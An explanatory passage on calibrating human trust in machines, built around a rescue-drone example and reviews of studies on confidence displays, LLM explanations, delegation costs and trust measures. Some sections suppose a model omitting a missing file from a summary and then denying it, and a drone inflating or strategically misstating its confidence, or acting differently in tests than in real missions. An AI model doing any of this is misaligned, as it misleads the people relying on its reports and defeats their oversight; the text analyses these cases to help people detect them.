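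Koriat (2012) replied that the benefit can arise without any discussion. A computer can take two people who have never met and use the answer of whichever one is more confident. This rule beat the better member of the pair on questions that most people get right. On questions that most people get wrong, Koriat (2015) reports, it did worse than the worse member, because people were more confident in the wrong answer than in the right one. In both accounts, confidence has to reach whoever makes the choice, and this is what matters for a machine. Koriat's result suggests that a number on a screen might convey confidence as well as a conversation does, but also that it can make a shared mistake worse. If both the drone and the crew tend to mistake an arm under plaster for debris, the more confident of the two may just be surer of the wrong answer.

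A person and a machine may also mean different things by the same number. Suppose the leader hears something and is 70% sure that a room is occupied, while Drone C, from the earlier comparison of three drones, states 90% confidence that it is empty. If the crew went by the higher number, they would skip the room, even though Drone C's "90%" reports are right less than half the time. The unit has to correct the drone's numbers against its record before anyone compares them with a person's. The 41% threshold shouldn't be applied to drones, because it comes from one simple visual task, and Bahrami and colleagues leave open whether it holds for others. But it is still reasonable to worry, as the threshold suggests, that adding a drone's opinion can make the joint decision worse when the drone sees far worse than the crew, as it may in heavy dust.

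### A robot's forecast of its own success

Most people have little time to learn how far to trust a machine's confidence. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), 155 people guided a simulated robot across a mostly hidden map to a goal. Falling into a crater ended the task, and debris pushed the robot off course if it was driving itself. People could switch at any time between driving it by hand and letting it drive. They started each task with five bonus points and lost all five if the robot fell into a crater, three if they gave up, and a tenth of a point for each move by hand, so they kept more points by letting the robot drive when it could manage the route.

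For some tasks the screen showed how confident the robot was of reaching the goal, on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". For some people this rating was based on the outcome score from Israelsen and colleagues' method, calculated from 100 simulated runs of the task. For others the software chose the rating at random, to imitate a robot with poor self-assessment. The researchers also varied how well the robot drove. One version followed its plan, while the other moved at random about half the time.

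People failed less often when they saw a rating based on simulations than when they saw none. The effect was moderate (Cramér's V of 0.22, where 0 is no association and 1 is a perfect one). People also gave up more often with a rating, and an abandoned task did not count as a failure, so the drop in failures may overstate how many more robots reached the goal. Giving up can still be the right decision, because it saves the robot. The researchers also left the random ratings out of this comparison, which is a bigger gap in the evidence because some of the benefit may have come from seeing any warning, accurate or not.

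People drove by hand more when the robot's confidence rating was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was higher, but they tended to follow the rating whether or not it was accurate. In the witness experiments, people quickly turned against a source that had been confidently wrong, but the researchers had pointed out the mistake to them. The robot's partners had to work out whether the ratings were wrong from a small number of tasks, and their own driving also affected the results. A unit can't expect its operators to notice a useless confidence display by themselves, so it has to test the display before they start using it.

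Accurate ratings did not significantly raise people's trust in the robot, while good driving raised it a lot. The first result is reassuring, because a rating of "very bad" should make people trust the robot less with that task, even if they come to think better of its honesty. Conlon and colleagues suspect that they also missed part of the effect by using Malle and Ullman's questionnaire, which covers reliability and capability but not whether a machine knows its limits.

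A forecast made before the task can also go out of date. On the *Royal Majesty*, an officer tested the navigation equipment shortly before departure and found it "perfect". It probably was, but the cable came loose about an hour later. A drone that reports its confidence at the front door needs to revise it when dust covers the camera, and to make the change obvious to a leader who has stopped looking at that number.

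### What people read into a chatbot's answer

Chatbots usually answer in ordinary sentences, so people have to judge their confidence from the wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. The 301 participants each read a language model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

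The researchers also measured each model's internal confidence, which people in the experiment never saw. For the multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer compared with the other options. For the trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and measured the probability it assigned to "true". They then compared how well this confidence and people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones.

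| Model | AUROC of internal confidence | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People did only slightly better than chance (0.5), although each model contained information that would have helped them. They also overestimated how often the models were right. The size of that overestimate may not generalize, because the researchers chose questions that covered the full range of the models' internal confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. On easier questions, the same estimates would have been more accurate.

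Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why the explanations don't show how uncertain the models are. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. A model may also write whatever best supports the answer it has already given, much as people find more reasons for a choice after making it. The experiment did not test either idea.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed the explanations. Each one began with a statement that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and came in one of three lengths. The longest typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest had about nine and gave no reasons. People had more confidence in answers when the wording was surer and when the explanation was longer, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of their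 estimates was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word ones, which is not a meaningful difference.

This wording was unrelated to the model's real confidence, since each question appeared with every style. To estimate the effect of matching the two, the researchers kept only the cases where they happened to match, such as "not sure" with low internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. That is good evidence that people can use wording that reflects a model's confidence. But nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose wording always did so, so we don't know whether people would learn to rely on the wording more or stop noticing it. The models are also old, and matching the wording to internal confidence would not help if a newer model's confidence is the same for nearly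 every answer.

Better estimates did not lead to better decisions. People also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Matched wording helped them see which answers were doubtful, but they didn't know enough to find better ones. A rescue leader has more options, because a crew can search a doubtful room. Before paying for a better confidence display, an organization should decide what its people will do when confidence is low.

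It can also measure how much information is lost on the way to the person. Drone B marked 30 of its 100 reports as doubtful, and its confidence had an AUROC of about 0.81. Suppose the leader notices only half of those marks and treats every other report as certain. If the missed marks are as accurate as the noticed ones, the AUROC of the leader's judgments falls to about 0.66. A clearer mark might recover that loss, but a better camera wouldn't. To check for such a loss, the unit can ask leaders during an exercise how likely each report is to be right and compare their answers with the drone's own numbers.

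### Whether reliability scores can replace trust

Dorsch and Deroy (2024) argue in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* that people might not need to trust a machine in a moral sense if they could see how reliable each output was. They doubt that current AI can be morally trustworthy, but their main point is that it would not help if it were. Their example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives child-welfare staff a score for each call that reports possible mistreatment. If the score reaches a threshold, the staff have to investigate. Otherwise, a human screener decides whether to investigate.

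Their argument has four steps:

1. Moral trust is useful when we don't know how well someone will do a task. You might let your partner cut your hair for the first time because you know they will be careful.
2. Developers can train and test a tool like this one on cases whose outcomes they know, so they can measure how reliable it is and have no such gap to fill.
3. The remaining danger is that the score for a particular family is wrong. A conscience would not help the screener to detect this, since a perfectly moral colleague can also misjudge a family.
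4. What would help is a second score, showing how reliable the first one is, along with an explanation of what it depends on.

The third step is the strongest, because even a drone that cared about the people under the rubble would need a clean camera, and the leader would need to know whether the camera was clean.

The fourth step has a technical problem. Dorsch and Deroy treat F1, one of the scores they propose, as the system's confidence in a particular case. F1 combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases that the system finds). The drone that found people in six of ten occupied rooms and raised no false alarms has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6, so its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.6 / (1 + 0.6), or 0.75. That single number describes the whole set of rooms, so the leader could not use it to choose which rooms to search again. The argument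 needs a probability for each case. Dorsch and Deroy also mention such probabilities, and the screening tool's statistical method can produce them, so the flaw can be fixed.

A reply in the same journal accepts much of this argument for narrow tasks but holds that reliability scores do not capture every problem. The training data may be old or may represent some groups badly, and an attacker may design inputs to fool the system. Bias in the choice of which scores to show can also be hard to detect. No new case is exactly like the training data, so people never know quite as much about the machine's reliability as they should. This gap is larger for general-purpose models, because nobody can measure them on every task people give them. The reply concludes that morally trustworthy AI, if anyone could build it, might still be useful alongside the scores.

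A confidence score from clear rooms is a poor guide to dusty ones, and a leader who sees "90%" can't tell which rooms it came from. But a moral machine may not solve this problem. Good intentions would not help the drone measure how much the dust had reduced its accuracy. A moral drone might warn the leader that it had never worked in such dust, which would be valuable, but engineers can build in that warning without making the drone moral. The reply also mentions trusting the people and institutions that choose the scores, which seems more practical for now.

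### Obstacles left out of a report

Both sides of this exchange say little about a machine that leaves something out. A machine can state its confidence accurately for everything it reports and still omit an obstacle that blocked part of the work.

Suppose a unit asks a language model to summarize a year of its drones' maintenance records, but the December file is missing. The model summarizes the other eleven months and doesn't mention the gap. Every figure may be correct, and a high confidence score for each one would be justified, but the reader would still be wrong about the year as a whole.

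This is a problem for the claim that communicating reliability is enough, at least if reliability means the chance that each statement is right. Dorsch and Deroy could answer that they limited their argument to systems trained on tasks with known answers, which excludes most of what language models do. They could add that testers can measure candor. For example, a tester can remove a file, count how often the model mentions the missing file, and report the result as another reliability score. That is a good answer for obstacles that testers think of, but for all the others, the reply is right that people will know less than they need to.

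But the example gives little support to the idea that people need a moral machine, because a well-meaning colleague can also forget to mention a gap like this. Instructing the model to list every file it could not open would address the problem more directly, and the unit could test whether the model does so.

An omission alone doesn't show whether the model overlooked the obstacle, judged it unimportant or hid it. A tester can narrow this down by asking the model directly whether anything blocked the work. If the model then names the missing file, it had the information and left it out. If it denies that anything was missing, even though its log shows that it tried and failed to open the file, the problem is more serious than a careless summary.

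A standard form for reports makes omissions easier to find. The main console on the *Royal Majesty* looked the same whether the ship's position came from satellites or from dead reckoning, because it was not required to show the source. A drone's report could include a required line listing any part of the room the drone did not see. The leader would then know whether "empty" covered the space behind the fallen wall, and could check that line against the flight record.

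## Decide how much to hand over, in both directions

After judging a drone's goal, accuracy and self-assessment, the rescue leader still has to decide whether to act on each report or send someone to look. The basic rule is to accept a report when the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the loss an error would cause, is less than the loss from checking.

Suppose a leader rates the harm of an error at 10 and the burden of a check at 3 on the same scale, and a check always reveals the truth. Checking is then worthwhile when the chance of error is above 30%, so the leader checks every report with less than 70% confidence and accepts the rest.

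### When a check is worth its cost

Drones A and B from the earlier comparison each report 80 of 100 rooms correctly. Drone A states 90% confidence every time, so the leader checks nothing, and the 20 errors cost 200. If its stated confidence were corrected to 80%, the leader would still check nothing, because the expected loss of 2 per room is less than the cost of a check. With Drone B, the leader accepts the 70 reports marked 95%, four of which are wrong, at a cost of 40, and checks the 30 marked 45% at a cost of 90, for a total of 130.

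| What the leader does | Errors accepted | Checks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every room | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| Accepts all of A's reports | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| Uses B's confidence | 4 | 30 | 130 |
| Uses a drone that marks exactly its 20 errors | 0 | 20 | 60 |

Drone B's confidence is worth 70 here, but only because it changes what the leader does. If a check cost 0.5, the leader should check every room, and if it cost 6, the leader should check none, so A and B would be equally good in either case. B's advantage is greatest when a check costs 2, because the total cost is then 100 with B and 200 with A.

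Some errors also do more harm than others. Wrongly reporting a room as occupied wastes a trip, while wrongly reporting it as empty may leave someone to die. If a wrong "empty" is 10 times as bad as making a check, the leader should check every "empty" with less than 90% confidence. A crew that skips rooms reported empty with a 5% chance of error is acting as if a missed survivor is less than 20 times as bad as a check, even though many people would rather not make that comparison.

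### Why self-assessment can't make up for bad intentions

Suppose Drone B's designers had rewarded it for speed. Each doubtful report sends the crew back to a room and slows the search, so training might lead the drone to report 95% every time. The leader would then accept all 100 reports, and the cost would return to 200. The software might still contain the information that separates the 30 doubtful rooms from the rest, but the leader couldn't use it.

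By checking enough rooms, the leader would learn that the drone's "95%" means 80%, but this would not recover the loss, because the rule would still be to accept every report. A drone that was actively working against the crew could do more damage, and the better its self-assessment, the more precisely it could mislead them. For example, it could state 95% for all 20 of its errors and 45% for 30 correct reports. The total loss would then be 290, with 200 from the errors and 90 from useless checks, which is almost as much as from searching the whole building without a drone.

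Accurate self-assessment can make up for a lack of knowledge, though. An honest drone that got only 60 rooms right but marked all 40 of its errors would cost 120, less than Drone B. The leader should therefore determine the drone's intention first. If its goal is in doubt, the leader should ignore its stated confidence and rely on the success rate the crew has measured. If the drone might also behave differently on a real mission than in tests, even that rate is unsafe to use.

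### Losses that don't average out

The rule works on averages, so it suits decisions the leader makes many times, with losses the team can absorb. It is a poor guide to rare catastrophes. If an error would mean a loss of 10,000, skipping a check makes sense only when the chance of error is below 3 in 10,000. It would take about 10,000 flawless trials to be reasonably sure of a rate that low, and few programs will have run that many under realistic conditions. A fixed limit is safer in such cases, like the Air Force's insistence that a person decide whether to use lethal force.

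The rule also treats each report separately, so it undervalues checks when errors occur together. Suppose a drone makes no mistakes with a clean camera but gets half its rooms wrong with a dusty one, and there is a 5% chance that dust has just covered the camera. Each report then has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so under the rule, you would accept all of the next 40. But checking the first room has a 2.5% chance of exposing the problem, and cleaning the camera would then prevent about 20 errors, saving 200. The check therefore saves about 5 on average and uses only 3. Occasional checks of confident reports are worthwhile even when no single report seems to need one.

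### The person's own skill

The example so far assumes that checks catch every mistake, but a crew searching in thick dust may catch only half of the drone's. Checking one of Drone B's doubtful reports would then save 0.53 × 0.5 × 10, or about 2.7, which is too little to justify the check. The leader should accept the report or, better, find someone who can search in dust. The Sandia model's "perceived risk", the forecast of how things would go without the machine, therefore matters here too.

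People seem to make this comparison intuitively. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1994), John Lee and Neville Moray reported that operators' use of automation followed the difference between their trust in it and their confidence in their own manual control. Lee's 1992 dissertation of the same title describes four experiments with a simulated pasteurization plant. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used three automatic controllers. Models of this type also predict later values from earlier ones, so some of the fit may come from operators leaving a controller as it was. The pattern held when the researchers changed the faults, and the individual biases matched the operators' general attitudes toward automation.

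Comparing the machine with oneself is sensible only if both estimates are accurate. A crew that is right about 75% of dusty rooms but believes it is right about 90% will reject a drone that it correctly rates at 80%. More information about the drone wouldn't help. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) suggest that overestimating oneself is the more common mistake. People in their study responded too little to AI predictions, more because they overestimated their own accuracy than because they underestimated the AI's. A unit whose crews ignore a good drone should therefore show them their own error rate first.

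The best policy in that study resembles the delegation rule. The AI decides the cases where it is confident, and people decide the rest after seeing its prediction. But showing them the prediction added almost nothing beyond the benefit of dividing up the cases. People also put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction, so a person's check may be worth less if they have already seen the machine's answer.

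### Advice the person has already had

A machine can be accurate and still add little to what a person knows. Suppose the leader has seen a list of tenants that shows an apartment is vacant, and the drone's software uses the same list. If the drone reports that the apartment is empty, its report partly repeats what the leader already knew. A leader who treats the report as fully independent counts the list twice, and may dismiss a rescuer who heard knocking. Economists call this double counting correlation neglect.

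In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) divide the effect of advice into the value of its new information and a penalty for combining it badly with what the person already knew. Advice does harm when the penalty exceeds the value. The same group, mostly at MIT, extended the theory and applied it to data in a study the university publicized in November 2026. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model a person answering a yes-or-no question with help from an AI.

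In the model, each of them holds a number of equally informative clues and adds them up into a score, which is positive if the clues favor "yes". (Formally, the score is the logarithm of how much likelier the evidence is if the answer is "yes" than if it is "no".) A person who completely neglects the overlap adds *β* times the AI's score to their own and answers according to the sign of the total. Here *β* is the person's trust in the AI, and a value of 1 gives its score full weight. The overlap, *λ*, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The advice makes such a person less accurate when

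*n*ₐ / *n*ₕ < 1 − 2(1 − *λ*) / *β*,

where *n*ₐ and *n*ₕ are the numbers of clues that the AI and the person hold. With full trust and an overlap of 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.8, so an AI with fewer than 80% as many clues as the person does harm. With an overlap of 0.5 it is zero, so even a weak AI helps. Halving trust lowers the 80% limit to 60%. Some undertrust can therefore protect a person who double-counts, although it also wastes more of what a strong AI has to offer.

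Double counting alone does little harm. By the model's formulas, a person who gives the AI full weight can lose at most about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy compared with working alone. Giving a weak AI far too much weight can reduce accuracy much more. The university's press release on WebWire, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, overstates the result by saying that a team with high overlap and high neglect will do worse than either member alone. In the model, such a team can do worse than its better member but never worse than both.

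Kong and colleagues then applied the model to data from an existing experiment, ChatBench, in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered alone, then saw a response from either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people.

| | With GPT-4o | With Llama-3.1-8b |
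|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Person with AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Estimated overlap | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Across both groups, the advice raised accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%. People with GPT-4o would still have been more accurate if they had copied its answers, while with Llama the difference was too small to matter. The estimated trust was only 0.285, a little over a quarter of full weight. At that level, the formula predicts harm only when the overlap is above about 0.86, far higher than in either group. The data also didn't fit the assumption that people ignore overlap completely. The experiment therefore gives no example of the harm that the press release emphasizes, and the more damaging mistake was giving good advice too little weight.

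Some of this apparent undertrust may come from information people didn't have. Kong and colleagues measured the AI's evidence by how often it answered each question correctly in up to 50 attempts, but people saw only one response. A response to a question the AI always gets right can look just like a response to one it gets right half the time, and we have seen that people are poor at telling such responses apart by their wording.

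The researchers also simulated a rule for cases where the person and the AI disagreed. The rule chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the person's stated confidence and the AI's record on the question. It chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements, while the real people did so in 70%, and it raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the people who had Llama's help. Kong and colleagues think this is because people could read Llama's reasoning and spot its mistakes, much as knowledgeable quiz players did better than those who went by reputation. A unit should therefore be slower to overrule a crew's judgment when the machine is mediocre and its errors are visible.

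Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a study by Nikhil Agarwal and others in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and did not account for having some of the same information as the AI. The study concludes that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI.

Designers could also reduce the overlap. Alex Moehring, one of the radiology researchers, suggested to MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that developers train AI to focus on what people are not already looking at. For a rescue crew, a drone that listens for breathing could be more useful than a more accurate drone that reports what the crew can already see through the door. Until such machines exist, the leader can ask what a report is based on and discount whatever the crew already knew.

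### When the machine has to trust a person

In a team, the machine also depends on people. If the drone marks a room as doubtful and a rescuer offers to search it, the drone's software has to plan around whether that search will happen and whether it will be any good. Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, a paper from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, offer a formal account that covers trust in both directions. They define one party's trust in another as a belief about the other's trustworthiness:

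*T*(*x*, *y*) = *B*ₓ(*TW*ᵧ(*x*)).

Here *TW*ᵧ(*x*) is how trustworthy *y* is toward *x*, and *B*ₓ is what *x* believes about that trustworthiness. Trust is appropriate when the belief matches *y*'s actual trustworthiness. Trustworthiness depends on both parties because the same rescuer may follow instructions from one machine and ignore them from another.

In the paper's example, a person drives a car by following an artificial agent's instructions, and the agent takes over in dangerous situations. To decide when to take over, the agent has to predict whether the driver will follow an instruction, which depends partly on whether the driver trusts the agent. The agent therefore needs a belief about what the driver believes about it. If it believes the driver trusts it when the driver has stopped following its instructions, it will take over too late.

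The agent must also assess its own trustworthiness accurately to keep the driver's trust at the right level. A drone that overestimates its accuracy could reassure a leader who was right to be doubtful. The researchers mention that an agent might change either its trustworthiness or only how people perceive it, for example by explaining its instructions. Perceptions are easier to change, so a buyer should ask which of the two a "trust calibration" feature changes.

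The formalization makes clear what has to match what, but it doesn't include a way of measuring either side. Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams*, describe how a machine might make the estimate in practice. They call a machine's trust in a person "artificial trust" and base it mainly on competence and willingness, as in Castelfranchi and Falcone's account. The process might go like this:

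1. The machine collects evidence, such as completed tasks and stated preferences.
2. It estimates the person's competence and willingness for each task. Willingness may depend on the effort involved, or simply on which task is closer.
3. It uses the estimates to divide up the work, perhaps taking the tasks that the person is least able or least willing to do.
4. It explains the division, and the person can correct it.
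5. It updates the estimates after seeing the result.

Suppose a rescuer would search a basement correctly 95% of the time but is only 80% likely to go in. The chance of a correct search is then 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%. A drone that searches basements correctly 80% of the time should go itself, even though the rescuer is the better searcher. If the rescuer confirmed that they were going, the drone should leave the search to them. The easiest way to improve the estimate is therefore to ask the rescuer, as Centeio Jorge (2026) also recommends in *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*.

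Behavior alone is harder to interpret. If a rescuer ignores an instruction to enter a room because he has noticed that the ceiling is about to fall, the software might record low willingness. Major Search was doing his job when he overrode his aircraft's turn in the early test, but software that treated every override as unreliability would have lowered his rating. A person should be able to see and correct such ratings.

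People don't always want a machine to consider what they are willing to do. In one of the Delft dissertation's studies, people wanted artificial teammates to consider their preferences only when the work was not critical, and in urgent work they cared most about efficiency. Centeio Jorge thinks that considering willingness may still keep people engaged in the longer term, and argues that a machine's trust in a person affects the person's trust in it. A rescuer who sees the drone recheck every room they have searched may start to doubt the drone, or stop searching carefully. The dissertation also warns that machines with the power to distrust people could harm them or undermine their autonomy. For example, if the drone's ratings end up in personnel files, a rescuer has a reason to choose easy rooms.

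### How language models treat a teammate's record

Two studies from 2026 tested how AI systems decide whom to rely on. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured trust by how often a model pays to check a teammate's work. Four agents play an escape game in which each holds one arithmetic puzzle, and the four answers together form a password. Each agent starts with four coins and can spend one to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently. If an agent submits the right password, every surviving agent escapes and keeps its remaining coins. A wrong password eliminates the agent that submits it, and if nobody submits a password, the game eliminates an agent at random.

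Three of the agents ran on the model under test. The fourth, D, followed a script that set when it would be wrong. Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no record of earlier games, to separate trust from general caution.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | D always right | D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
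| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The four more capable models checked much less when the team had a good record, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. After one early failure, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at D, up from 7% without memory. Opus and Sonnet still aimed about a quarter of theirs at D and spread the rest over teammates that had never failed. (Sonnet checked no more often than if D had always been right.)

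Most of the checks that disappeared were on teammates other than D, although Chen reads the fall in checking as trust in D. GPT-5.1 made only about 0.2 checks per game on D even without memory, so D can account for at most about 0.2 of the fall of 2.4. The models seem to have gained confidence in the whole team, which is still a reasonable response to a good record.

The spacing of the failures also mattered. Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at D when D failed in the first two games, compared with 24% when D failed in games one and five. Chen argues that a model that simply counted evidence would not behave this way. But two failures in a row can be a sign of a lasting fault, such as dust on a camera, which would justify more suspicion. The comparison is also uneven, because a third of the games Chen counted for the spaced failures came before the second failure.

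GPT-5.1 earned the most coins under every pattern of failures, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the fewest. Across the patterns with failures, 99% of Flash's deaths came from rounds in which nobody submitted a password. Chen concludes that requiring agents to check as much as possible is not a safety policy. That is right for work where delay is dangerous, but this game is designed to penalize hesitation. The study also had only five runs per model with a reliable D and ten for each pattern of failures, and its puzzles were simple arithmetic. The best policy might be quite different for a crew that had time to check and could not risk a mistake.

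### Whether the checks were worth buying

Counting a model's checks doesn't show how many it should have made. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) solved this by writing 324 scenarios in which every probability and cost is known, so they could calculate the best action at each of three decisions.

In one scenario, the model must get three jobs done. It can delegate each job to a partner or pay for a backup that always succeeds. There is a 70% chance that the partner is good at jobs of type X, in which case it succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise it succeeds 30% of the time. The first and last jobs are of type X, and between them a software change may alter the partner's ability. Suppose the model delegates the first job and the partner succeeds:

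1. The chance that the partner is good at X rises from 70% to (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3), or 87.5%.
2. The software change has a 40% chance of resetting that ability to even odds, so the figure falls to 0.6 × 87.5% + 0.4 × 50%, or 72.5%.
3. The partner's chance of succeeding at the last job is 0.725 × 0.9 + 0.275 × 0.3, or 73.5%.
4. Failure on that job costs 12, so delegating it has an expected cost of 12 × 0.265, or 3.18. The backup costs 3.50, so the model should delegate.

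If the partner had failed the first job, delegating the last one would have an expected cost of 5.88, and the model should buy the backup. The partner's result on the second job should make no difference, because that job is of another type. The machine is applying the same rule as the leader, which includes giving less weight to a record from before a software update.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the seven models tested, making 99.0% of decisions correctly and getting all three right in 96.9% of scenarios. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest share of correct decisions, at 80.9%, and Qwen3.8 27B got all three right least often, in 56.5% of scenarios.

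The other six models often paid for tests they didn't need. In 32 scenarios the best first step was to skip testing, yet Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. More than half of the unnecessary tests (61 of 108) would have been useless even if free, because they could not have lowered later costs. A leader makes the same mistake by sending someone to confirm a report about a room that the crew will search anyway.

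Some of the same models missed chances to learn from ordinary work. In a route-planning scenario, booking both advisers' routes costs slightly less at first than booking one (1.837 against 1.860), but the model then learns only that at least one route worked, not which one. Booking one route reveals whether that adviser was right, which improves later decisions and lowers the expected total from 9.28 to 8.68. Sonnet 5 chose the better first step in only one of 15 scenarios of this type, while Sol chose it in all 15. On seven tasks that came in two versions, Sonnet 5 bought a useful audit every time one was on offer but never chose the option that would have taught it as much through the work itself, so counting only its checks would have made it look careful.

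Models also reacted in the right direction but too strongly. In one pair of scenarios, the best choice was a basic contract after a partner's success and a more expensive performance contract after a failure. Sonnet 5 and Gemini chose the performance contract after success and an even more protective one after failure. Giving models the exact probabilities of the partner's possible states did not reliably help. Haiku used them to correct six decisions but got five others wrong that it had previously got right, so its difficulty was largely in turning a belief into a choice.

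These scenarios are easier than real work in one important respect, because the instructions state how often a good or bad partner succeeds. A drone would have to estimate that for a tired rescuer from a few searches. Sol's score shows that a current model can apply the delegation rule almost perfectly when it is given these success rates, but not that it can estimate them itself. Each model also went through each scenario only once.

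A unit can test both in an exercise. One rescuer follows a script that includes wrong reports on some rooms, for instance only those in the basement, while the drone's software decides which of the rescuer's rooms to search again. If the drone rechecks every floor equally, it wastes battery on rooms it could leave to the rescuer. If it stops rechecking after ten good reports from upstairs, the unit should not let it rely on rescuers' reports from the basement.

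## Check whether trust is well placed and repair it when it is not

The rule for accepting or checking a report works only if the rescue leader knows roughly how often the drone is right. A leader who misjudges this can follow the rule perfectly and still leave someone behind. To compare the leader's trust with the drone's accuracy, a unit has to measure both on the same scale, because nobody can say whether a trust rating of 5 out of 7 is too high for a drone that gets 80% of rooms right. The simplest way is to ask the leader how many of the drone's next 100 reports will be correct.

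### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three tests of whether trust matches the machine. One is calibration, which compares how much a person trusts the machine with how well it performs. If a drone delivers 80 correct reports in 100, a leader who expects 90 overtrusts it by 10 points, and one who expects 65 undertrusts it by 15.

Resolution is about change. When the machine gets better or worse, trust should move by as much. Suppose two leaders work with a drone that dust affects badly:

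| Conditions | Drone's success rate | First leader expects | Second leader expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 95% | 79% | 85% |
| Light dust | 75% | 75% | 65% |
| Heavy dust | 55% | 71% | 45% |

The first leader's average trust is 75%, which matches the drone's average success rate. But between clear air and heavy dust, the drone's success rate falls by 40 points and this leader's trust falls by only 8. The second leader's trust also falls by 40 points, but it is always 10 points too low. With the costs used earlier (10 for an error and 3 for a check), a leader should check whenever the success rate is below 70%. The first leader therefore accepts reports in heavy dust that need checking, at an extra cost of 1.5 per room. The second makes unnecessary checks in light dust, at an extra cost of 0.5 per room. The second leader's mistake is also easier to correct, because adding 10 points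 to every estimate fixes it, while the first leader has to learn how dust affects the drone.

Specificity is how closely trust matches the machine's reliability for each function and at each moment. If the drone is right about people 90% of the time and about gas 60% of the time, a leader who expects 75% for both is 15 points too low for people and 15 points too high for gas. Or suppose dust covers the camera for ten minutes of a 40-minute search. The drone is right 90% of the time with a clean camera and 50% with a dirty one, so its average for the whole search is 80%. A leader who expects 80% throughout has the correct average but trusts the drone too little while the camera is clean and too much while it is dirty.

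Choosing skeptical operators may not prevent overtrust. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high for complacency, a general tendency to trust automation, noticed 53.4% of an automated system's failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine. This is one result, but it is a reason to test operators' judgments of the particular drone rather than their general attitude.

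Most research on trust calibration uses weaker tests than these. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 papers and found three methods. The most common is to check whether people rate a reliable system as more trustworthy than an unreliable one, but people can do so and still overtrust both. The second is to correlate trust with reliability, but a correlation ignores how much trust changes. Both leaders in the table would get a perfect correlation of 1, even though one hardly reacts to dust. The third method, used in 18 papers, is to compare people's actions with the best ones they could have taken, which comes closest to what a unit needs. None of the 96 papers reported a field study.

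### What the questionnaires measure

In *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams*, Ficke, Carmody and colleagues (2022) report that the two questionnaires researchers use most are the set of ratings Mayer and Davis wrote for managers and the Trust in Automated Systems survey. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the survey in 2000, and Wischnewski and colleagues found it in 16 of their studies. It has 12 statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system", which people rate on a seven-point scale.

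The trust scale by Jian and colleagues is more popular than its origins justify. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database note that the researchers tested single words, then turned them into statements without reporting how, and may never have tested the statements.

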